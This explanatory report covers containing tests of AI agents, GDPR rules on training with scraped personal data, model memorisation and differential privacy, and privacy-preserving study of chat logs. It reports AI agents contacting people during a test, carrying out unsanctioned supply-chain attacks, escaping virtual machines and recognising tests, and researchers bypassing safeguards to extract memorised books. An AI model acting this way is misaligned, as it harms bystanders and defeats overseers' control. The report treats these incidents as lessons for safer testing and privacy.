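Some of this is becoming standard advice. In October 2026, US agencies published voluntary practices advising operators to restrict agents to an approved list of connections, send that traffic through a monitored gateway and plan for shutdowns, including when a monitor fails (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Anthropic now requires outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to isolate the models from the internet by default, check the system's security before testing and monitor the tests throughout (Dey, *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*).

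Notification and repair are less developed. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so a developer's contact list may need to be that long. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the British government plans to examine how to support people affected by such incidents. A developer could decide in advance to pay a maintainer for the hours spent checking code after an incident.

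Teams should also be careful about relying on past tests when they answer the first question. After 100 runs without an incident, a team can be 95% confident only that the incident rate is below about 3% per run. At 3%, another 122 runs would produce three or four incidents on average. The calculation also assumes that nothing has changed, and a more capable model may behave differently.

The table applies the four questions to the three cases.

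| Question | Linux patches | Reddit comments | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could it reach? | Maintainers, and Linux users if a flaw got through | Posters and other readers of the threads | Potentially anyone the agents could contact online |
| Did it need live access? | Perhaps, but with permission from the project's leaders | Mostly not, since volunteers could have taken part | Only to download tools |
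| Who could stop it? | The researchers, since nobody else knew | The researchers, since the moderators didn't know | AISI's staff, but nobody was watching live |
| Who heard about it, and when? | Individual maintainers heard about the flaws, by the researchers' account; the project learned of the study later | Moderators after it ended, and users about six weeks later | GitHub and affected people, after AISI discovered it |

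The second question would have made the most difference to the Minnesota study. Companies often hire security testers to attack them without warning most of their staff, but someone in charge agrees to it first. The researchers could have asked the leaders of the Linux project for the same kind of permission. The leaders couldn't fully consent on behalf of volunteers, so recruiting maintainers who agreed to receive a few flawed patches over the next year would have been even better. After several months, most would probably have stopped looking out for them.

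The Zurich committee had in effect already raised the second question when it told the researchers to follow the platform's rules. A checklist would have helped only if someone could have stopped the study when the researchers ignored the answer.

AISI would have had to answer the first question by saying that its agents could reach almost anyone online, which should have led it to use a filtered connection and live monitoring. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. The checklist wouldn't have caught the faulty prompts, but they would have mattered less if the agents had been unable to contact anyone.

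People who want to run a test tend to be optimistic about it, so someone outside the team should check the answers. The Minnesota researchers apparently believed they had taken enough care not to harm anyone.

### Whether closed tests are realistic enough

The main objection to cutting a test off from the internet is that the test may underestimate how dangerous the model is, because a real attacker would have internet access. A developer might then release the model with weak safeguards, which could harm many more people than the bystanders protected during the test.

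A model may also behave differently if it detects that it's being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that identified the institute by name from inside a closed environment, despite measures to prevent this. AISI still can't say when the agent in the July incident recognized that its actions were real, so even live access doesn't guarantee that a model treats a test as real.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought monitoring built for the test should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said more bluntly, "You just don't test without monitoring." Both seem to think live access can be acceptable, but only with monitoring.

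Developers can recover much of the lost realism without live access. OpenAI has built an "offline world" of stored web pages for its agents to browse, and considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A real maintainer had to deal with the same kind of behaviour in July, but the simulations let AISI study it without involving a maintainer.

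Stored pages can't show how a real person would respond to an agent's lies. To find out, a developer can set up a private copy of a software project and pay experienced maintainers to review its patches, after telling them that some contributors may be AI agents. This warning might make the maintainers more suspicious than usual, so the agents might look less persuasive than they are. The developer can allow for this when interpreting the results. Live access should be a last resort for questions that such a study can't answer.

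AI agents can get out of a test environment that was meant to be closed. OpenAI kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. When it set its own agents to look for weaknesses, they found ways to get limited internet access through almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard. Other agents escaped from the virtual machines that were supposed to contain them. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws it found, but a team should still have its monitoring and contact list ready before it starts a test it believes is closed.

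## Deciding whether personal data may be used for training

People whose writing ends up in a training set are also bystanders, and they far outnumber the people affected by any runaway test. The US Common Rule largely exempts public posts, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects them as personal data. A company that copies these posts in Europe needs a legal ground and must be able to show that it had one.

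### Why "public" doesn't settle the matter

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has probably the best-known account of why people can reasonably object when someone reuses their public posts. Her theory, contextual integrity, treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. It holds that every social setting has norms about who may pass on what. She describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor who tells a patient's employer about the patient's illness breaks the norm because the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the information is the same.

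In 2016 a Danish student published data from about 70,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid, including answers about sex and drugs, in a file anyone could download and search. The student told critics that the data was already public, but users had shown their profiles to people looking for a date, and few would have expected their answers to be published this way.

Nissenbaum presumes against a new flow of information that breaks a setting's norms, but allows it if it serves the setting's purposes better than the old one did. A chatbot that has learned from a parenting forum and gives other parents sound advice arguably passes this test, while a system that helps an insurer guess which families are ill does not. Because a general-purpose system can do both, the theory is better at explaining why people object to scraping than at settling whether it should be allowed.

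### Finding a legal ground

Suppose a developer wants to train a general chatbot on 10 million posts from a parenting forum that anyone can read without an account. One million of the posts are in a section on children's health. Another 300,000, scattered across other sections, mention somebody's illness. Users post under pseudonyms.

The developer first has to establish whether the posts are personal data. Posts written under pseudonyms can be, because a post that gives a town, three children's ages and a rare diagnosis identifies a family to anyone who knows them. Even a dull post may lead back to its author's profile if someone pastes a sentence into a search engine. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice to explain that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for an independent recipient that has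 no realistic means of identifying anyone. That might help a company that receives thoroughly cleaned text from a supplier, but it won't help a developer that scraped the posts itself and knows the address of every page.

Of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data, only consent and legitimate interest could apply here. The developer has no contract with the authors, no legal duty to train a chatbot, no need to use the data to save a life, and no public task assigned by law.

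Consent fails for scraped text because it has to be specific and informed, and the developer doesn't know who most of the authors are. People who accepted a forum's terms didn't agree to whatever a stranger might do with their posts ten years later. Someone who describes a neighbour's depression also can't consent on the neighbour's behalf. And people may withdraw consent at any time, but a developer can't easily honour a withdrawal once it has trained the model. Consent works much better for a company's own users, who can switch a setting on or off before the company trains on their conversations.

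### The three steps of legitimate interest

Developers therefore mostly rely on legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained how to assess this ground in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked for the opinion because national authorities had no common position on AI models. The assessment has three steps, and a developer must pass all of them.

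The purpose step requires the developer's interest to be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples of interests that may qualify include developing a conversational agent to assist users. "Improving our AI" would be too vague. The EDPB expects authorities to ask what type of model the developer is building, what it should be able to do, and whether it will be sold or used internally. A developer of a general-purpose system can't list every use but can answer those questions, so this step is fairly easy.

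Using personal data to build the chatbot is **necessary** only if the data serves that purpose and the developer has no less intrusive way to achieve it. The amount of data must be necessary too. Our developer could train two small models, one with the forum data and one without, and leave the forum out if it makes no measurable difference.

The answer is less clear when the forum posts would improve the chatbot only slightly. The EDPB compares scraping with alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". On that wording, a developer could justify taking the posts if the chatbot would be slightly worse without them. But the board also quotes, in a footnote, an adviser to the Court of Justice who argued in an older case about a register of foreign residents that an alternative need only perform adequately. Under his test, a developer that could train a decent chatbot on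 licensed books and anonymised text would have trouble defending most of its scraping. Developers prefer the first reading, and a court in Cologne, which has considered the matter more closely than any other, adopted something like it.

**Balancing** means checking that the interests and rights of the people in the data do not override the developer's interest. The result depends on how sensitive the data is, how much of it there is, whether it concerns children, what the model might do with it, and what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB also warns that indiscriminate scraping can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. For example, a parent might stop asking online about a child's seizures and miss out on useful advice, even if no model would ever have repeated her post.

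The GDPR comes closest to Nissenbaum in its concept of reasonable expectation. The posts are public, which counts in the developer's favour, but the people who wrote them have no relationship with the developer and were writing for other parents. Even if everybody now knows that AI companies scrape the web, this shouldn't carry much weight, because otherwise developers could make scraping lawful simply by doing enough of it. The EDPB similarly holds that a company doesn't create a reasonable expectation merely by disclosing what it does in a privacy policy.

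If the balance tips against the developer, it can add safeguards, but only those that go beyond what the law already requires will count. For scraped data, the EDPB suggests measures such as these:

- leaving out websites on sensitive subjects, and sites that object to scraping in a machine-readable file
- replacing names and email addresses with fake ones
- waiting a reasonable time between collecting the data and using it, so that people can exercise their rights
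- letting anyone opt out without giving a reason
- letting people report that the model has reproduced their data

With all of these in place, the developer has a reasonable case for training on the nine million general posts, but a weak one for training on the health section, where nearly every post concerns a sick child.

### When the data is sensitive

Passing the balancing test isn't enough for posts about illness. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless a separate exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions.

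The exception most relevant to scraping covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice reads it narrowly, requiring that the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the information available to the general public. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT added that the data being publicly accessible doesn't prove this intent. A politician who announces a cancer diagnosis at a press conference clearly meets the test, and a mother who writes about her own migraines on an open forum might. Her description of her son's epilepsy doesn't meet it, because he didn't make that information public himself.

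In a 2023 case against Meta, the court also held that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Suppose our developer skips the health section and runs a filter that catches 95% of the other posts about illness, leaving 15,000. Read literally, the ruling makes the other 8.7 million posts unlawful to use as well, along with almost any large scrape of the web. European authorities haven't generally treated such scrapes as unlawful. But because the rule depends on whether the data can be separated at the time of collection, developers have a reason to skip whole sections before downloading them and to filter while they collect, instead of cleaning up afterwards.

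### Telling people, and letting them object

A company that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a month. The GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have given them. The EDPB insists that anyone scraping data may use the exception only if they fully meet its conditions.

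Our developer can't write to authors it knows only by pseudonym, but the forum's operator can. If the developer never asked the operator to post a notice or message its members, it will struggle to show that informing them was impossible. It should also publish its own notice naming the forum. Separately, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These summaries help only a little, because few parents will read one to find out whether their forum is in it.

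Under Article 21, people can also object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling reasons that override theirs. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that this right becomes largely theoretical after training. The developer should therefore announce its plan, wait perhaps three months, and remove the posts of everyone who objects before training starts.

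The EDPB proposes an opt-out list on which people identify themselves by their accounts on particular sites. This helps people who write posts, but it doesn't help a woman whose neighbour mentions her depression on a forum, because she has no account there and doesn't know about the post. For people like her, leaving such posts out of the training data is the only protection likely to work.

### Whether training a commercial model is scientific research

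The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research than other uses of personal data. Article 5 presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose for collecting the data, and lets researchers keep data for longer. Article 89 makes this conditional on safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. Researchers can also refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research. If training a chatbot counted as research, a company with years of old customer records could train on them much more easily.

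The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), adopted in April 2026, list six factors for deciding what counts as scientific research. An activity that meets all six is presumed to be research, and an organisation that misses some has to explain why its work should still count. The final version may differ, since the draft was open for public comment until June 25, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research* (2026).

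A start-up that studies bias in generative AI models with a university, one of the draft's examples, qualifies, but a retailer that analyses its customers' purchases for marketing does not. The table compares the start-up's research with a typical frontier developer's main training run. The right-hand column is a judgment, since the draft doesn't discuss such a case.

| Factor | Start-up's bias study | Training a commercial model |
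|---|---|---|
| Methodical approach | Yes, the funder requires it | Usually |
| Ethical standards | A university board reviews the project | Seldom any outside review of the data |
| Results others can check | A peer-reviewed paper | Few, if data and methods stay secret |
| Independent, qualified researchers | Yes, they choose questions and methods | Qualified, but management sets the goals |
| Aim of adding to general knowledge and wellbeing | Yes, alongside commercial use | Secondary to the product |
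| Potential to advance knowledge | Likely | Sometimes considerable |

There is a reasonable case for letting the company rely on the research rules. Under the GDPR's preamble, research should be read broadly to include "technological development and demonstration" and privately funded research. The EDPB accepts that research may serve commercial interests and that companies may keep trade secrets. Large training runs test hypotheses, for example about how performance grows with the amount of data, and scientists have learned a good deal from language models. A developer that publishes its methods, data sources and finished weights gives outsiders more to check than many academic papers do.

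However, the EDPB also holds that the concept of research may not be stretched beyond its common meaning. A drug company's clinical trial, another of its examples, produces published knowledge about a disease, whereas a training run mostly produces a product, and the knowledge stays inside the company. If technical sophistication were enough, nearly any software firm could call its development work research, and the exception would in effect replace the rule for the companies that hold the most data.

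The second argument seems stronger for a closed commercial model. A reasonable test is whether the company would do the same training run even if it could publish nothing about it. If so, research isn't why it needs the data. The company could still rely on the research rules for a separate experiment, such as training small models to measure how often they repeat personal details, as long as it has the experiment reviewed and shares the results.

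Even if the project counted as research, our developer would still need a legal ground, although the EDPB says that genuine research often carries significant weight in the balancing test. The research rules also don't by themselves lift the ban on using sensitive data. To use the health section, the developer would need explicit consent, a national or EU law that permits the use, or posts that the patients themselves had manifestly made public.

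The research rules also create a loophole similar to splitting a study under the Common Rule. A university can lawfully compile a dataset for research and publish it, and a company can then train a product on it. The company needs its own justification, because the university's research purpose doesn't cover the company's use, but a company without one will be stopped only if somebody notices. Universities could make such reuse harder by releasing these datasets only to researchers who accept conditions on further use, one of the safeguards the EDPB recommends.

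### What courts and authorities have decided

The most important ruling so far favours developers. Meta planned to start training its AI on May 27, 2025, with public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it. On May 23 the court refused, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive alternative. The court also gave weight to Meta's safeguards, which included telling users in advance, leaving out private messages, removing some direct identifiers, and letting people object or make their posts private. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, had already asked for improvements and decided not to block the plan.

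The court reasoned that users who wrote sensitive things about themselves in public posts had made that information public. If they wrote about someone else, the prohibition on processing sensitive data would apply only once that person asked Meta to remove the data. The court took this idea from the Court of Justice's treatment of search engines. This approach makes large-scale training possible, but it relies on people to request removal when most don't know they are in the data, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ruling.

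The decision's reach is limited. The court decided in urgent proceedings, after only a summary examination, and its decision doesn't bind other courts. The case also concerned Meta, which could notify its users directly. Our developer can't notify the parents on somebody else's forum, so its case is weaker than Meta's on notice, expectations and the right to object.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from using Italians' data in March 2023, days after a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because OpenAI had trained its models without identifying a legal basis. On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante was the wrong authority (ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the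 Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026)).

EU law gives a company with an establishment in one member state a single lead authority there. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined the company. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier violations. The Italian court disagreed, because an authority keeps that power only if it adopts its final decision before the company has an EU establishment. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that other national authorities had already sent their files to the Irish authority.

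The judgment doesn't mean that OpenAI's training was lawful, because no court has ruled on that. The matter presumably now falls to the Irish authority. It would also be risky for developers to assume that they have little to fear because fines are rare. PPC Land cites EDPB figures showing that only 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, but an authority can also order a company to erase an unlawful dataset or, in a serious case, the model.

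Canadian regulators have reached a firmer conclusion under a federal privacy act that relies mainly on consent and has no general ground like legitimate interest. The act exempts only certain kinds of public information, and in 2021 regulators held that photographs scraped from social media by the face recognition company Clearview AI weren't among them. In May 2026 they found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land. California's privacy law, by contrast, largely excludes information that people have made available to the general public. A developer that trains one model for the whole world can't satisfy these regimes separately, because offering Canadians a version trained without their posts would require training a second model.

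### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to settle some of these disputes. The amendments are part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the omnibus that postponed parts of the AI Act. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, and a new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that turns up incidentally in training. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, urged the EU to adopt both.

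The member states dropped Article 88c in an earlier round of talks and then brought it back. They agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position contains a version of the article, numbered 88bis.

People disagree about what the new article would do. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans", and his group claims that using personal data for AI would become lawful automatically. According to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI*, however, the article specifies that developing or running an AI system is not in itself a legitimate interest, so a company would still have to explain why it needs the data, what alternatives it considered and how it weighed the effects on people. If that is right, the three steps would remain and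 noyb overstates the change. Schrems could still be right about the practical effect, because an authority may hesitate to rule against a use that the law mentions with approval.

The clearer loss for individuals is the unconditional right to object, which the Commission had proposed. The member states replaced it with a reference to the ordinary right in Article 21, under which a person has to give reasons and the company can sometimes refuse. An unconditional right would have been a small burden on developers, since many already offer an opt-out, and a parent would not have had to explain why she doesn't want data about her son's epilepsy used for training.

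The exception for sensitive data is more carefully drawn. A note from the Council of the EU's presidency suggested limiting it to "incidental and residual" processing, where the company didn't set out to use sensitive data. The 15,000 posts that slipped through our developer's filter would probably qualify. The million posts in the health section would not, because anyone who scrapes a section on children's illnesses intends to collect health data. This limit is sensible, and much more achievable for developers than a rule that treats a whole dataset as sensitive because of one stray post.

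The member states also want a common definition of scientific research and would leave the definition of personal data unchanged, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. None of this is law yet, and negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November 2026 (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026)). A developer that starts a training run before the changes become law must justify it under the existing rules.

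## Limiting what a model reveals and what staff learn from conversations

Researchers usually protect participants by replacing their names with codes. This works fairly well for a table of test scores but poorly for the text that a language model trains on. The model can memorise a passage well enough to reproduce it later, and that passage can identify someone without naming them.

A model can also work out facts that a writer never stated. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich had GPT-4 guess traits such as age, income and location from people's Reddit comments, and its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Vocabulary, style and passing remarks all give clues. For instance, someone who complains about a "hook turn" probably drives in Melbourne.

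Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent a model from profiling strangers, because the model applies general knowledge to text that a user gives it. A developer can train its model to refuse such requests, but anyone who downloads open weights can undo that training. Developers have more ways to limit memorisation than to limit profiling.

### How much deployed models memorise

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early language model, could reproduce people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. Developers have since added safeguards, but much newer commercial models have still reproduced long passages of their training data.

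In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the first Harry Potter book four deployed models would reproduce nearly word for word. In tests run in August and September 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of it, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two models. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and all four models have newer successors. Most of the team's experiments with other books recovered no more than 10% of the text.

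Models with open weights memorise books too. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), researchers report that Meta's Llama 3 models memorised some books about ten times as much as their own worst-case estimates.

These percentages are weak evidence of how likely a model is to repeat a private person's forum post, because models memorise text more readily when it appears many times, and passages from Harry Potter appear all over the web. The people most at risk are probably those whose details many sites have copied, such as the victim in a widely reported crime. But Carlini's team also recovered passages that appeared in only one document, so a post that appears only once isn't entirely safe.

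### Comparing the safeguards

Developers have five main ways to reduce the risk.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it costs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering personal details before training | Nothing formal | Some useful text | Spot checks find names or addresses in the cleaned data |
| Deduplication (removing repeated text) | Nothing formal | Computing time, and less weight on good sources | Tests recover passages whose copies differed slightly |
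| Output filters | At most, no exact matches with a list | Wrongly blocked answers, and a list of private data to protect | Reworded copies get through |
| Unlearning | Usually nothing, short of retraining | Some loss of ability | The material returns after further training |
| Differential privacy | A limit on the influence of one record | Large losses in quality, and more computing | Auditors find a coding error or too narrow a definition of a record |

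Filtering alone doesn't stop memorisation. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemma 2 models memorised a detectable amount of text, even though Google had filtered certain personal information out of their training data. Newer Gemma models memorised less because Google had changed how it designed and trained them.

Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often. However, developers repeat good documents on purpose so that the model learns more from them. Sinha and colleagues used some documents up to seven times.

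An output filter checks the model's answers before users see them. It's often the quickest response to a complaint, but it leaves the memorised text in the model, and people can run open-weight models without it. It can also be slow to improve. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results and waited 90 days, but their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text. It is hard to tell whether the model has lost the text or only stopped producing it. In 2024 Shengyuan Hu and colleagues showed that a little further training on loosely related material could bring back supposedly unlearned text. Developers should therefore test unlearning by trying to reverse it, particularly before releasing open weights.

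### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is the only one of the five with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose two training sets, D and D′, are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. Training involves chance, so either set could produce many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

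Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any result can become because of one record. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a developer trained on a particular woman's post. If epsilon is 2 and we ignore delta, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.39. That would raise the odds to at most 7.39 to 99, a probability of about 6.9%. Most observers would learn much less.

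The guarantee covers one record, so for someone who appears in k records, epsilon is k times as large.

| Records about the person | Epsilon | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 35.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 80.3% |
| 7 | 14 | 99.99% |
| 10 | 20 | Over 99.9999% |

With ten records, the guarantee is practically worthless. The observer won't necessarily become certain, but the mathematics no longer rules it out.

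The definition also doesn't cover inference from general patterns. If a model learns from millions of people that a certain phrase is common in Glasgow, it can guess that a stranger who uses it lives there, even if it never trained on anything the stranger wrote.

### VaultGemma's guarantee and its price

Google released VaultGemma in 2025 as the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. It has one billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. At each training step, the software calculated how each piece of text would change the model, capped the size of that change, and added random noise to the total. Each step used about 518,000 pieces of text to keep the noise small compared with what the model was learning.

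Sinha and colleagues report an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A record in their guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 English words, rather than a document or a person. A long document can fill several sequences, and each repeated copy counts separately. A short account of a child's illness that appeared seven times in the training data would therefore have an epsilon of up to 14. Most documents appeared fewer than three times, but someone who posts on a forum every week could still be in hundreds of sequences.

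The team found no memorised text when it tested about a million samples of the training data. That test alone can't rule out a memorisation rate of three in a million, which across 13 trillion tokens would mean tens of thousands of memorised sequences. A formal limit is valuable because it also covers leaks that tests miss.

Differential privacy substantially lowered VaultGemma's quality. On a test of trivia questions, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy. On easy science questions, it scored 51.8% against 71.3%. Sinha and colleagues describe its overall usefulness as similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), its factual accuracy on science topics averaged 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Some of these gaps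 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training.

A frontier developer is unlikely to accept such losses for its main training run. Using differential privacy is more realistic when it trains an existing model on its users' conversations. The developer knows which chats belong to whom, so it could treat everything one user has written as a single record, which is impossible with scraped text. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the original training data remains unprotected. The developer could avoid this by stating exactly which data the guarantee covers.

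### Deletion requests after training

Suppose a mother asks a developer to erase her posts about her son's epilepsy, and the developer has already trained a model on them. The developer can delete the posts from its stored data, leave them out of future training runs and block answers that repeat them, but the current model keeps what it learned from them. Retraining the model without the posts would remove that information, but it would cost millions of dollars, and no developer will spend that much on one request.

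A reasonable compromise is to filter the outputs immediately and honour all pending requests when the next model is trained from scratch. The developer should tell the mother when that will happen. It should also tell her if it builds the next version on the old one, because the posts may then still have some influence. If the model's weights are public, the developer can only stop offering the old version and ask others to do the same.

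Companies don't always make clear what a privacy request will achieve. OpenAI offers a form to "remove personal information from ChatGPT responses". The privacy group EPIC found that the form affects the chatbot's output and not the underlying data, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Companies Use Deceptive Tactics To Block Data Opt-Outs, Study Finds* (2026).

The mother's rights also depend on whether the model counts as anonymous, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, since it contains only numerical relationships between fragments of words. That December the EDPB took the stricter view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract the data or obtain it by asking the model questions, using any means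 reasonably likely to be used. National authorities have to judge this case by case.

The EDPB's view fits the evidence better, since a model's weights can be enough to reproduce a book. A developer that wants its model treated as anonymous should keep records of its filtering and memorisation tests. Differential privacy would strengthen the claim of anonymity, but an authority should ask how many records one person could have in the training set.

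### Studying conversations without reading them

Chat logs are often more sensitive than text on the public web, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post. But developers have good reasons to study them, such as finding out whether people use a model for medical advice or fraud. Anthropic and OpenAI have built systems that let researchers do this without reading the chats.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system, which works as follows:

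1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. Software puts similar answers into groups.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks these summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.
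6. The system sorts the groups into broader categories for staff to browse.

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, because differential privacy is difficult to apply to written summaries. Tamkin and colleagues instead rely on several imperfect barriers. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final summaries. In a separate test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio identified the right broad topic 94% of the time.

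Anthropic relaxes these protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final privacy check and can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees may then read conversations the company has flagged. These exceptions seem necessary for catching people who break the rules, but the privacy Clio offers therefore depends partly on company policy.

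OpenAI took a narrower approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations and picked one message from each. They excluded deleted chats, users who had opted out of training, and users who said they were under 18. A tool called Privacy Filter removed identifying details. Models then assigned each message to categories from fixed lists, using up to ten earlier messages for context, and the researchers saw only the categories.

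For about 130,000 users, the team also compared chat topics with jobs and education. An outside vendor held the employment data, which came from public sources, in a "clean room" where researchers could run only approved calculations. Six authors and then the vendor had to approve each calculation, and results had to cover at least 100 users. Harvard's review board approved the study. Still, few of those users would have expected OpenAI to connect their chats with their careers, and the team could have sent them a notice.

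Fixed categories reveal less private information than written summaries, because a label such as "health advice" can't include a diagnosis. But they can't reveal a use that nobody thought to list, whereas Clio is good at finding such uses. A developer could use fixed categories for routine statistics and keep written summaries for questions that need them.

### What the summaries could still leak

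A summary can expose someone without naming them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarizing conversations. Some of the chats in it were invented medical ones, and the attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of these using only the person's age, gender and one symptom. They didn't attack Anthropic's live system, and they reported the weakness to the company, which said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

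The privacy risk has grown because Anthropic now shares results outside the company. In 2026 it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each study about 250,000 conversations through Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights, and then published the summaries. Its staff checked every summary first. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they couldn't. They did link one group of chats to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to require many more users per group.

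The two results are compatible because the teams assumed different attackers. The Imperial team worked only from what Anthropic had published. Annamalai and colleagues assumed a more active attacker, whom Anthropic considers possible but impractical. Anthropic may be right about today's risk. But it can't take back published summaries, and it hopes to admit more researchers, so the next audit should include the more active attacker.

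Keeping people from reading the chats also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, which nobody can check against the conversations. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Asking a few hundred users for permission to read their chats would give researchers a better check.

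### The conversations that people do read

These research systems don't cover everything that companies do with chats. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information.

OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors for this work, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. They read excerpts of real conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate several possible answers from one to seven. They don't see usernames, and Privacy Filter removes names, addresses and phone numbers first, but OpenAI admits the filter can miss unusual identifying details. Reviewers also see a summary of the user's past chats, sometimes including a location, which makes users easier to recognise. In the usage study, a detail that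 slipped through the same filter would have reached only another program, but in Project Lily a human reviewer sees it.

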